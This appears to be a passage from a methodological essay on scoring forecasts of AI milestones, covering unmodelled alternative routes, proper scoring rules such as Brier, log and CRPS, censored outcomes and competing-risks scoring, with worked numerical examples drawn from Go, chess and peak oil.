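# Scoring forecasts of AI capability thresholds when unmodelled alternatives change the outcome

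## How a forecast can have a sound model and a wrong date

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually give a date for a milestone, such as a test score, a win against a human champion, or a system that can do a certain job. The date is normally based on an account of how the milestone will be reached, often a trend in the performance of one method, and that account can be right even when the date is wrong.

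Suppose that in early 2024 a forecaster studies a method, A, which scores 50 percent on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) and gains 10 points a year at current spending. She projects that A will pass 90 percent in early 2028. In early 2026, A scores 70 percent, as she projected, but that same month a rival method she never considered, B, scores 91 percent. She was right about A's progress, but her date for passing 90 percent was two years too late because she hadn't accounted for B.

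A *threshold forecast* is a probability that a stated measure will reach a stated level by a stated date, such as a 30 percent chance that some system scores 90 by the end of 2026. A *date forecast* spreads probability over all the dates on which an event could happen and the possibility that it never does. A single date, such as "2028", is a date forecast that omits most of this information. The *headline forecast* is the probability or date that the forecaster publishes as her view of what will happen. The *core model* is the stated mechanism and inputs from which she derived it. In this case, it consists of A's starting score, the level of spending, and the yearly gain that the spending buys.

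A *route* is one way to reach a threshold or avoid a limit. B is an *unmodelled alternative*, meaning a route that the core model left out and that changed the outcome. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within a decade, and he helped design a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking. Nearly forty years later, in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, he said he had not understood that brute force, the examination of enormous numbers of positions, would bring computers level with people. Brute force was a route he had overlooked, but it does not meet the definition because it was not why his forecast failed. No program of any kind was champion by 1967, and brute force made little progress until long after that.

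The last term is *resolution criteria*, the written rule that decides whether and when the event has happened. The board game Go shows how the choice of rule can change the date. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and Science News' *Year in review* (2016) treated that match as the milestone. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then top of the world rankings, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates superhuman play to that year. A forecast of 2015 was therefore exactly right, one year early or two years early, depending on the rule.

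### What an unmodelled alternative does to the outcome

The simplest way Method B can make a forecast's date wrong is by reaching the threshold sooner. Go is the standard example. Brundage (2016) recalls in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that in 2014 Rémi Coulom, who designed the Go program Crazy Stone, guessed that a win over the best humans was about a decade away. AlphaGo beat Lee within two years.

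An alternative can also remove a limit that the forecaster predicted, so that the forecast event never happens or later reverses. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert forecast a peak in American oil output. Output peaked in 1970, and the long decline that followed seemed to confirm his forecast, as Deming (2023) recounts in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. New technology then carried output past the 1970 peak in 2018. A forecast of this kind can look correct for decades before it fails, so its grade depends on when it is scored.

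In the remaining case, the alternative reaches the threshold, perhaps on time, but in a way that makes the threshold meaningless. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, not just a chess program, and as temperamental as people. It might decline a game because it was bored and preferred to discuss poetry. He based this on his view that real intelligence depends on being able to step outside the system one is working in, and that nobody could confine a program with that ability to a single game.

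In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could do nothing except play chess, beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes how such programs work. They list every possible move, then the replies, then the replies to those, as far as the hardware allows. They drop the branches that involve plainly bad play, and score the positions at the ends of the others by simple rules about the worth and placement of the pieces. In *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis notes that Deep Blue could only "generate a next move of extraordinary quality" and could not answer the question of whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one.

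Hofstadter gave no date or probability, so there is no date error to measure. His mistake was to assume that a program would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Someone who shared that view and forecast that a program would beat the champion in 1997, and that general intelligence would therefore arrive that year, would have had the right date for the chess win but the wrong model, the reverse of the forecaster with method A. Hofstadter conceded the point early, after Deep Blue took a single game from Kasparov in February 1996, when he told a reporter that "you can bypass deep thinking in playing chess", much as one can fly without flapping wings.

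Writing after the 1996 match, which Kasparov had come back to win, Davis called Hofstadter's speculation "thoroughly disproved", although the machine could so far beat only "almost anyone". Yet he also held that the match proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weakness and exploiting it. That claim about the model could be tested, and the rematch a year later went against it. But Davis had added that the essential point about abstraction would stand even if a later program overcame this ability within a chess match. That may be so, but if no match result could have counted against the point, Kasparov's 1996 win was not evidence for it.

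### Missing route, wrong input or bad luck

An unmodelled alternative is only one of the reasons why a date can come out wrong. Go back to the benchmark that fell in 2026, and change the story. There is no method B. Laboratories spend twice as much on A as the forecaster assumed, A gains 20 points a year, and A itself reaches 90 in early 2026. Her mechanism held, because a given outlay bought the gain she said it would, but one of her inputs was wrong. (An error of this sort, a growth rate for algorithmic efficiency set far too low, is what Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* blames for the late date in the Biological Anchors report, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI.)

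In another version of the example, she estimated the spending correctly and published a full date forecast with a 10 percent chance that the benchmark would be beaten by early 2026, but A happened to have two good years. There may be nothing to fix in this case. If a forecaster makes many forecasts that each give a 10 percent chance of an early arrival, about one in ten should arrive early. If none ever did, she would be stating her uncertainty badly.

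Each explanation calls for a different response. If the forecaster missed a route, she should search more widely for other methods. If an input was wrong, she should measure spending better. If she was unlucky, she should leave the model alone. But when the benchmark is passed, the only evidence is one event that came two years before its forecast date, which fits all three explanations. Telling them apart requires further evidence, such as how A was progressing, what the laboratories spent, and what range of dates the forecaster had published. Even then the cause can remain unclear, as the case of Go shows.

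Before AlphaGo, Go programmers had a real core model. Their leading technique was Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many games with random moves from a given position, counts how often each candidate move leads to a win, and spends more effort on the promising branches. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose own program Fuego worked this way, wrote in July 2014 that the technique with "a dash of knowledge" added would eventually match human grand masters, but they gave no date. The record to that point was encouraging. According to figures in a mailing-list post, *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, the program Zen19 rose from 1-dan to 5-dan on one Go server between 2009 and 2012, on the scale for strong amateurs. Schaeffer and colleagues noted, however, that progress had slowed since the technique's first years.

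AlphaGo then added two neural networks. Google Research's *AlphaGo* explains that one predicts likely moves, which narrows the search, and the other estimates the winner from a position, so the program need not search to the end of the game. Brundage gives one good reason to call this a missing route, which is that AlphaGo outperformed the existing programs that relied on tree search even without using its own.

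He also gives several reasons to call it a wrong input. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier Go program had reported. DeepMind put 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook's rival project had one or two, and it trained the networks on a large collection of recorded games. The smallest version DeepMind tested, with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, would have ranked only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from around 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional.

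There may not even have been a large error to explain. Brundage cites Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs to superhuman play in four years. Brundage counts this as one year off. In early 2015, Brundage asked a games researcher, who said five years at most. Coulom's estimate of a decade was one expert's guess, and nobody had polled the field properly. Brundage concludes that it "isn't obvious" whether AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

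That seems right as far as it goes, though his hardware argument is weaker than it first appears. The ratings show what more processors did for AlphaGo. They do not show what the same processors would have done for Crazy Stone, and Brundage himself wanted to see someone try. The fairest comparison he could think of was with Facebook's program, but it ran on a different mix of processors, and it went offline after AlphaGo's victory. (This will often happen. Once one route has reached the threshold, people lose interest in the others, and the evidence about where they were heading stops.)

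More data would not let us divide AlphaGo's rating points cleanly between its neural networks and its processors, because the value of the hardware depended on the method. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* lists better programs, faster chips, parallel computing, neural networks and corporate money as causes of the improvement, all of them at work at once by early 2016. The same page notes that faster processors did little for Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, because the programs had no way to use the extra power. A form of Monte Carlo tree search introduced in 2006 changed that.

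Whether a route counts as missing or modelled depends on what the forecaster wrote down. AlphaGo still used Monte Carlo tree search, so a defender of the 2014 model could say that tree search with added knowledge won, as predicted, or that a different route overtook it. Either reading leaves the model looking sound. Yamashita's extrapolation follows the strength of the best programs, whatever their method, so it has no missing route. If the trend speeds up, the growth rate was wrong. AlphaGo therefore counts as an unmodelled alternative for the 2014 model and an input error for Yamashita's extrapolation. Unless the forecaster has fixed the core model in writing beforehand, she can choose whichever label makes her forecast look better afterwards.

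### Two questions

Two questions need separate answers. How good was the published forecast? And what did the outcome show about the model?

The published forecast's score depends only on the headline forecast, the resolution criteria and the event. The forecaster who wrote "2028" without qualification made a claim about every route to 90 percent, including those she had not thought of, so a miss caused by method B counts fully against her. The error is hers because she could have set aside some probability for routes she had not identified, or said she was forecasting only method A, and she did neither.

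The date alone is not enough to judge whether the model is sound. A stood at 70 in 2026, as projected, which is limited evidence for the model. Nobody knows yet whether A would have reached 90 in 2028 or levelled off at 80, and if the laboratories all switch to B, nobody may ever find out.

Evaluating the model, even after its date has proved wrong, helps in forecasting the next benchmark. If A kept to its projected path, the forecaster can keep her estimate of A's growth and focus on looking for other methods. If A had stalled at 55 while B went past it, the headline forecast would have missed by the same two years, but she would also have to discard her estimate of A's growth.

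## Scoring rules for forecasts of dates and thresholds

A score for a published forecast is only useful if the forecaster cannot improve it by publishing something she does not believe. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a formula that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" in 1950, and John McCarthy stated the general condition for such a formula in 1956.

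A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Most recent work treats the number as a penalty, so lower is better. Write $S(P,y)$ for the penalty on forecast $P$ when the outcome is $y$. A forecaster who believes the probabilities $Q$ but publishes $P$ expects an average penalty $S(P,Q)$, which weights the penalty for each outcome by its probability under $Q$. The formula is a *proper scoring rule* if

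$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

for every $P$ and $Q$, so that no other report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

### How an improper rule rewards misreporting

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 30 percent chance that some system will score 90 on a benchmark by the end of 2026. A natural penalty is the absolute difference between the probability she publishes, $p$, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her expected penalty is then $0.3(1-p) + 0.7p$, or $0.3 + 0.4p$. This is lowest at $p = 0$, so she does best to publish 0 instead of the 0.3 she believes.

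A forecaster who believes an event has a 30 percent chance of happening may report any probability $p$. If her penalty is the square of the gap between $p$ and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), her expected penalty is $0.3(1-p)^2 + 0.7p^2$, which equals $0.21 + (p-0.3)^2$. This is lowest at $p = 0.3$, so she does best by reporting what she believes.

A scoring rule can also reward a forecaster for misreporting her probabilities for dates. Suppose she gives 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029 and "2030 or later" probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent, and her reward is the probability she gave to the year that comes up. If she publishes these figures, she expects a reward of 0.26. If she publishes 100 percent for 2028, she expects 0.40. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, concede that this linear score has intuitive appeal,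 but show that it is improper because it favours exaggerating the probabilities of the most likely values. In a forecast of an AI milestone, she would then delete the other probabilities, including the small ones on early dates, which are her only allowance for a route she has not thought of.

### Three proper scores

The squared gap is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question,

$$\text{Brier} = (p-y)^2 .$$

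The *log score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

$$\text{Log} = -\ln p(y).$$

Under the logarithmic score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gave the actual outcome a probability of 50 percent scores 0.69, one who gave it 10 percent scores 2.30, and one who gave it 1 percent scores 4.61. A forecaster who gave it zero scores infinity, and her average stays infinite however well she forecasts later.

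The *CRPS*, or continuous ranked probability score, is for dates and other quantities. Let $F(s)$ be the forecast probability that the event has happened by date $s$, and let $t$ be the date on which it happens. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,t) = \int \big(F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{t \le s\}\big)^2 \, ds ,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{t \le s\}$ is 1 if the event has happened by $s$ and 0 if it has not. The formula looks harder than it is. Choose any date $s$ and ask, "Will it happen by $s$?" The forecaster's probability is $F(s)$, the answer is 1 or 0, and the squared difference is her Brier score on that question. The integral adds up those Brier scores over every possible $s$. If the forecast comes in whole years, the integral becomes a sum over year-ends.

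The CRPS also scores a single date on the same scale as a full distribution. Someone who publishes only "2028" scores 0 on each "by year $s$" question she gets right and 1 on each she gets wrong, so her total is the number of years she was off by. If the event happens in 2026, her CRPS is 2, but her log score is infinite because she gave 2026 zero probability.

The log score depends only on the probability given to the year that came up, so it gives no credit for a near miss. If a forecaster gives 2026 a 10 percent chance and puts the other 90 percent on 2030 or later, and the event happens in 2026, she gets the same log score, 2.30, as the forecaster above who expected 2028. But her ranked score, summed over the four year-ends from 2026 to 2029, is 3.24, which is worse than the other forecaster's 1.40. Statisticians disagree about which treatment is better. Gneiting and Raftery quote José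 Bernardo's view that only the probability close to the true value should count, call it debatable, and note that atmospheric scientists have argued for scores that respect distance. For dates, the atmospheric scientists seem to have the better case, since a planner who prepared for 2027 is much better off in 2026 than one who prepared for 2035.

The choice of scoring rule matters because two proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel note. They also report that two forecasting sites use different rules: Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the results may therefore be choosing which forecaster ranks first.

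### Two forecasters, one of whom leaves room

Suppose forecaster A, who gave probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10 percent, based them on a model of one method. Forecaster B accepts A's model but thinks that each year there is also a 15 percent chance that an unidentified method will reach the threshold, independently of A's method. A's figures imply a 90 percent chance that the threshold will not have been reached by the end of 2026. B multiplies this by 0.85 to get 76.5 percent, so he gives 2026 a probability of 23.5 percent. For the end of 2027, he multiplies A's 70 percent by 0.85 twice to get 50.6 percent. He subtracts this from 76.5 percent, which gives 2027 a probability of 25.9 percent. He calculates the later years in the same way.

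| Threshold falls in | A's probability | B's probability | A's log score | B's log score | A's ranked score | B's ranked score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 23.5% | 2.30 | 1.45 | 1.40 | 0.88 |
| 2027 | 20% | 25.9% | 1.61 | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 2028 | 40% | 32.2% | 0.92 | 1.13 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2029 | 20% | 13.2% | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 2030 or later | 10% | 5.2% | 2.30 | 2.95 | 1.40 | 1.86 |

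Each ranked score is the sum of four Brier scores, one for whether the threshold is reached by the end of each year from 2026 to 2029. A's probabilities are 10, 30, 70 and 90 percent. If the threshold is reached in 2026, all four answers are yes and her score is $0.9^2 + 0.7^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 1.40$. If it is reached in 2028, the answers for 2026 and 2027 are no, and her score is $0.1^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.20$. B's probabilities are 23.5, 49.4, 81.6 and 94.8 percent, which give scores of 0.88 and 0.34 in the same two cases.

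B has moved probability from 2028 and later into 2026 and 2027. If the threshold is crossed in 2026, his log score is 0.85 higher than A's. If it is crossed in 2028, A's central guess, B's score is 0.22 lower than A's. The gap grows to 0.65 if the threshold isn't crossed until 2030, because B kept expecting a surprise and each year without one lowers his score relative to A's.

Whether a forecaster should leave room for unnamed routes depends on how often they arrive. If A's probabilities are correct, B's log score is worse than A's by 0.10 on average, and if B's are correct, A's is worse by 0.11. On the ranked score, the average loss is 0.07 in either case. A forecaster who adds a 15 percent yearly chance out of modesty will therefore score worse on average if unnamed routes hardly ever arrive. Someone who had to publish one of the two forecasts and wanted the better expected log score should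 choose B's if she thought it at least 47 percent likely to be the correct one. A blend of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be correct, would have a still better expected score because it matches what she believes.

B's score for 2026 is 1.45 even if A's own method reaches the threshold first, because the total score depends only on the year. Giving credit for the right route requires a forecast for each route.

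### Scoring before the event has happened

Many AI forecasts run for decades, but evaluators want scores sooner. When they score the forecasts, some of the events will not have happened yet. The data on those events are *censored*, meaning evaluators know only that the event had not happened when observation stopped.

It is tempting to score just the events that have happened. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show what goes wrong. They work at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where a flood forecast runs for seven days and the river often stays below the flood mark throughout. They simulated 10,000 products, each of which fails after three random stages that last three months, two months and one month on average. Five invented forecasters predict the date of failure:

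- Lucy knows only the overall spread of failure times.
- Muli also knows how long the longest stage will last for each product.
- Hannah knows the length of the two longest stages.
- Penny knows what Hannah knows, but expects the remaining stage to take half as long as it really does on average.
- Omar also knows what Hannah knows, but expects the remaining stage to take three times as long.

Lucy, Muli and Hannah each make the best possible use of what they know, so any sound score must, given enough cases, rank Hannah first, Muli second and Lucy third.

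| Score (lower is better) | Lucy | Muli | Hannah | Penny | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all failures known | 1.374 | 0.949 | 0.495 | 0.576 | 1.001 |
| Log score, all failures known | 2.275 | 1.858 | 0.992 | 1.290 | 1.429 |
| Linear score (improper) | -0.122 | -0.186 | -0.502 | -0.670 | -0.251 |
| CRPS, only failures within 4 months (improper) | 1.749 | 0.841 | 0.315 | 0.237 | 1.127 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, 6 months | 0.627 | 0.440 | 0.232 | 0.275 | 0.380 |
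| Threshold-weighted CRPS, 12 months | 1.339 | 0.920 | 0.479 | 0.558 | 0.943 |
| Threshold-weighted log score, 6 months | 1.475 | 1.140 | 0.546 | 0.711 | 0.786 |
| Threshold-weighted log score, 12 months | 2.243 | 1.827 | 0.969 | 1.260 | 1.397 |

About 21 percent of the products had failed after four months. When Taggart and colleagues scored only those products, Penny beat Hannah, although Penny's forecasts are systematically too early. Late failures were left out of the average, so predicting them too early did not worsen a forecaster's score. A forecaster who knew about the selection would publish her probabilities as if failure within four months were certain. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, describes the same incentive in rain forecasting. If an agency grades forecasts only for the hours in which at least 20 mm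 fell, its forecasters do best to predict, every hour, the amount they would expect if heavy rain were certain. Similarly, a ranking of AI forecasts based only on milestones that systems have already reached will favour forecasters who tend to predict early dates.

The remedy is to fix a cut-off date $\tau$ in advance, keep every forecast, and count only the part of each that concerns dates before $\tau$. For the CRPS this means stopping the integral there:

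$$\text{twCRPS}_\tau(F,t) = \int_0^{\tau} \big(F(s) - \mathbf{1}\{t \le s\}\big)^2 \, ds .$$

"tw" stands for "threshold-weighted", and the threshold here is the cut-off date, not a level of capability. If the event happens before $\tau$, the log score is the ordinary one. Otherwise it is $-\ln(1-F(\tau))$, the log score for the statement "not by $\tau$". Both versions are proper for the part of the forecast before the cut-off, and in the experiment both ranked Hannah first at 6 and 12 months.

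Forecasters A and B can therefore receive scores at the end of 2027 even if the threshold has not been crossed. A gave that outcome a 70 percent probability and B gave it 50.6 percent, so their log scores are 0.36 and 0.68. Their ranked scores, summed over only the 2026 and 2027 questions, are 0.10 and 0.30. A leads because two years have passed without the surprise that B thought fairly likely.

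The cut-off can change the order of forecasters who are both imperfect. On the threshold-weighted CRPS, Omar beats Muli at 6 months and loses to him at 12. Omar knows more, which helps his score on early failures, but he overestimates how long the remaining stage will take, and over the longer period that bias hurts his score more than his knowledge helps it. (Their order also differs between the ordinary CRPS and the ordinary log score, an example of proper scores disagreeing.) An evaluator must therefore publish the cut-off beforehand, as she must the choice of rule, and it must be a fixed calendar date. If she ends the scoring period on the day a famous milestone is reached, the cut-off depends on the outcome and the guarantee no longer holds.

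### The dispute over the survival-CRPS

A similar-looking formula has caused trouble. In *Countdown Regression*, Avati, Duan and colleagues (2018) wanted to train models that use health records to predict when patients will die. Most patients in those records are still alive. Their *survival-CRPS* is the ordinary CRPS for a patient who has died. For a patient who is still alive, it counts only the probability that the model assigned to death before the last observation. They state that this score is proper because it is a special case of the threshold-weighted CRPS.

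Rindt, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks*, proved that it is not proper. With a fixed cut-off, forecasters get the best score by reporting that the event is certain to happen by then, whatever they believe. In the paper's worked example, where lower is better, the true distribution scores 3.884 and a false one scores 1.646. The log score for censored data, which they prove is proper, ranks the true distribution ahead of the false one.

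The fault also affects A's forecast. Suppose the cut-off is the end of 2027. If the threshold has been reached by then, the survival-CRPS still penalises A for her doubts about 2028 and 2029. If it hasn't, the score ignores those years. Doubt about the later years can therefore worsen her score but never improve it. On the yearly version of the score, her expected penalty is 0.33 if she reports honestly and 0.30 if she pretends that the threshold is certain to be reached by the end of 2028.

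The critics are right, since one counterexample is enough to show that a rule is improper. Taggart and colleagues found the same fault in their simulation, where Penny scored 0.005 and Hannah 0.007 with a two-month cut-off. To fix it, an evaluator only has to stop the integral at the cut-off whether or not the event has happened, which turns the survival-CRPS into the threshold-weighted CRPS. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, accept the objection and give the same corrected formula.

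The method also handles cases in which observation stops at an unplanned time, by weighting later dates according to the chance that observation would have lasted that long. This weighting assumes that, once the known features of each case are taken into account, the stopping time is unrelated to the date of the event. Medical researchers can often defend that assumption, but it is harder to defend for an AI benchmark, whose owners may well retire it when the leading systems are close to beating it.

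### Medians, mean dates and "never"

Forecasters often publish a single date instead of a distribution, and an evaluator needs to know what that date stands for to score it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) matches squared error with the mean of the forecaster's distribution and absolute error with its median, the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. A mismatch can reverse the ranking. When Taggart and colleagues applied absolute error to the five forecasters' mean dates, Penny beat Hannah by 0.706 to 0.729. When they applied it to the medians, Hannah beat Penny by 0.686 to 0.754.

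A fixed cut-off makes it impossible to score mean dates soundly, but the median can still be scored. Suppose the last 10 percent of A's forecast, "2030 or later", all falls in 2031. Her mean date is then about 2028.1. If it all falls in 2040 instead, her mean is 2029.0. The two versions give the same probabilities for every year up to 2029, so nothing that happens by the end of 2029 can favour one over the other, and no scoring formula with that cut-off can make 2028.1 the best answer for the first and 2029.0 the best for the second. This is the core of Taggart and colleagues' proof that no sound score for mean dates exists under a fixed cut-off. The median is 2028 in both versions because $F$ reaches 50 percent before the cut-off.

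The same holds for other quantiles, such as the date by which the forecaster is 90 percent sure the event will have happened, and for ranges between two quantiles. To score a median, the evaluator replaces any forecast or outcome date after the cut-off with the cut-off itself, then takes the difference between the two dates. The drawback is that, with a cut-off at the end of 2029, medians of 2035 and 2090 get the same score.

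Some forecasters also think that the event may never happen. A 10 percent chance of "never" means that $F$ levels off at 90 percent. The mean date is then infinite, and so is the ordinary CRPS, because it adds a small penalty for every year, forever. The threshold-weighted scores still work because they use only the values of $F$ up to the cut-off. They have to treat "never" and "after the cut-off" alike, since waiting can't confirm that something will never happen. But a later cut-off increases the penalty for a wrong "never". If a forecaster gives "never" 30 percent and the event happens in 2030, her penalty is at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$ for each later year before the cut-off. The total is at least about 0.45 with a cut-off in 2035 and 1.8 with one in 2050.

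### What one outcome can show

A proper score guarantees only that honest and accurate forecasters do best on average, so a single event is much weaker evidence of who forecasts better. If B's probabilities are exactly right, there is still a 50.6 percent chance that the threshold is reached in 2028 or later, and A gets the better score in all of those years. The worse forecaster would therefore win slightly more often than not. If A's probabilities are right, B wins 30 percent of the time.

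The gap between two log scores shows how far one outcome should shift an observer's opinion. B gave 2026 a probability 2.35 times as high as A did. An observer who thought the two forecasts equally likely to be correct should be 70 percent confident in B's after an arrival in 2026, and 55 percent confident in A's after an arrival in 2028. It would take between 70 and 80 independent questions of this kind to tell the two forecasters apart with reasonable confidence, meaning that the average gap in their log scores was twice its standard error. One outcome is strong evidence only against a forecast that nearly ruled it out. If A had given 2026 one chance in a thousand, an arrival in that year would have favoured B by 235 to 1.

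Telling forecasters apart takes far more cases when they are closer in skill. In the simulation, Muli's forecasts are better than Lucy's by construction. But with a cut-off at 6 months, the dates by which each was 90 percent sure of failure usually both fell after the cut-off, so they scored the same. Taggart and colleagues could not distinguish the two forecasters by these dates with 10,000 cases, and needed 500,000.

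These counts assume that the questions are independent, but questions about AI seldom are. Suppose twenty questions cover twenty benchmarks, and one new method beats them all in 2026. A forecaster who did not allow for it deserves all twenty of her bad scores, but together they are little more evidence of poor judgement than a single mistake. If no such method appears, she gets twenty good scores and looks far more skilful than one uneventful period can show.

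A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If the scores on $m$ questions all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is as reliable as the average of

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With twenty questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9, and no number of further questions of the same sort can bring it above 2.

Taggart and colleagues compared two flood forecasting systems at eight places in one river catchment, with forecasts issued at 665 different times. One storm can flood all eight places, so they averaged the eight scores at each time and tested the 665 averages rather than the 5,320 separate scores. Their test also allowed for the similarity between one forecast and the next. An evaluator of AI forecasts could likewise average the scores of all the benchmarks that one advance might beat, and count the result as a single case. Choosing the groups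 would be harder for her, because the catchment is known before a storm, but which benchmarks a new method affects becomes clear only after it arrives.

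## Scoring a forecast when another route arrives first

If any method reaches the threshold in 2026, forecaster A has a log score of 2.30 and forecaster B has 1.45. Suppose a rival method reaches it, and the method A modelled is still short of it at the end of the year. A could object that 2.30 is an unfair measure of her model, because the model covered only that one method, which did nothing she thought unlikely. To judge how much of this objection is right, an evaluator needs forecasts that give probabilities to routes as well as to dates.

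Medical statisticians call this the problem of competing risks. *Competing Risks* (Rodríguez, 2001) describes women who start using an intrauterine device. A woman may stop because she becomes pregnant, because her body expels the device, or because a doctor removes it. Researchers can record which of these happened first, and when. They may also want to know how long women would keep the device if expulsion never happened, but they cannot learn this from the records alone. A's objection raises the same sort of question about when her method would have reached the threshold without a rival.

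### Probabilities for each route

The routes to a threshold are *competing events*, meaning events of which the first to occur ends the wait for the others. Let $T$ be the year in which some route first reaches the threshold, and $J$ the route that does it. The *cause-specific hazard* of route $j$ in year $t$ is the chance that it reaches the threshold in that year, given that no route has done so before:

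$$h_j(t) = P(T=t,\ J=j \mid T \ge t).$$

The *cumulative incidence function* of route $j$ is the chance that it has reached the threshold first by the end of year $t$:

$$F_j(t) = P(T \le t,\ J=j) = \sum_{u \le t} S(u-1)\,h_j(u),$$

where $S(u-1)$ is the chance that nothing had reached the threshold by the end of the year before $u$.

B accepts A's dates for her method and gives an unidentified rival method an independent 15 percent chance of arriving each year. If both methods arrive in the same year, that counts as a win for A's. B's forecast by route is then as follows.

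| Year | A's method first | Rival first | Neither by year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10.0% | 13.5% | 76.5% |
| 2027 | 17.0% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| 2028 | 28.9% | 3.3% | 18.4% |
| 2029 | 12.3% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
| Total by end of 2029 | 68.2% | 26.6% | |

In 2027, for example, the hazard of A's method is 22.2 percent, because A gave that year 20 of the 90 percentage points she had left after 2026. B thinks there is a 76.5 percent chance that nothing arrives in 2026, and 22.2 percent of that is 17.0 percent. The bottom row gives the two cumulative incidences.

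B agrees with A that her method has a 90 percent chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2029 if work on it continues, but he gives it only a 68.2 percent chance of getting there first. Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues explain in *Understanding competing risks* (2011) that each event's cumulative incidence depends on all the hazards, so a treatment that lowers the hazards of two events can raise the cumulative incidence of one if it lowers the other's hazard by more. Similarly, a chip shortage that slowed A's method a little and the rival a lot would make A's method more likely to win. Its win would then be poor evidence that A had judged its speed correctly.

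### The log score for a date and a route

Guan (2021), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*, extends the log score to forecasts of this kind. If route $j$ reaches the threshold first in year $t$, the penalty is

$$-\ln P(T=t,\ J=j),$$

and if nothing has reached it when observation stops at $c$, the penalty is $-\ln P(T>c)$.

B gave a 13.5 percent probability to a rival route arriving first in 2026, so he scores 2.00. A's model has only one route. If her forecast means what the model implies, she gave the rival route zero probability and her penalty is infinite. If she published dates and made no claim about routes, she has no forecast to score on this question, and her score of 2.30 for the date stands. A *catch-all probability* of just 1 percent a year, set aside in advance for routes she had not identified, would have given her a finite score of 4.71.

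B's penalty of 2.00 can be split in two ways. Allignol and colleagues describe competing events as a two-step process in which the combined hazard determines when an event happens and the relative sizes of the hazards determine which event it is. On that view, 1.45 of B's penalty is for the date and 0.55 is for the route, because he thought an arrival in 2026 had a 57 percent chance of being the rival's. Rodríguez instead splits the probability of the data into one factor for each route, and each factor is the one a statistician would get by treating wins by the other routes as censoring. B's penalty is then 0.105 for A's method, because he gave a 90 percent chance that it would not have arrived, and 1.90 for the rival, because he gave only a 15 percent chance that it would have. A's penalty for her method is also 0.105, so the whole difference between their scores comes from what they believed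 about the rival.

Guan proves that the score is strictly proper if the time at which observation stops is independent of both the date and the route. The rival's win counts as an outcome rather than an end to observation, so it does not violate this assumption, but retiring a benchmark early could. Guan's claim that honest forecasting is the only optimal strategy under any pattern of stopping is slightly too strong, because if observation always ends by 2027, two forecasts that differ only about 2028 and 2029 get the same score.

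*Survival Models* (Alberge, Maladière and colleagues, 2024) proposes a later rule that scores a forecast at a single date, the horizon. By then, either one of the routes has reached the threshold first or none has, and the rule takes the log score of the probability the forecast gave to that outcome. With a horizon at the end of 2027, B gave 22.4 percent to a rival win and scores 1.50, whether the rival won in 2026 or 2027.

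A case gets no weight if observation stopped before the horizon and before any outcome occurred. To make up for the missing cases, the rule divides each remaining penalty by the chance that observation would have lasted long enough to record that outcome, so a case with a 50 percent chance of staying under observation counts double. Alberge and colleagues prove that the rule is strictly proper for the probabilities at the horizon, provided that the weights are right and that, among cases with the same known features, the time when observation stops is unrelated to the date of the event. If an evaluator follows every benchmark to a fixed date, every case has a weight of 1 and neither condition is a concern.

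### A model that the outcome hardly tested

A's objection is partly right. Her model of her own method gave a 90 percent probability to "not yet" at the end of 2026, which was correct. Scored as a forecast of that method alone, counting only the time until the rival arrived, it gets 0.105, which is close to perfect.

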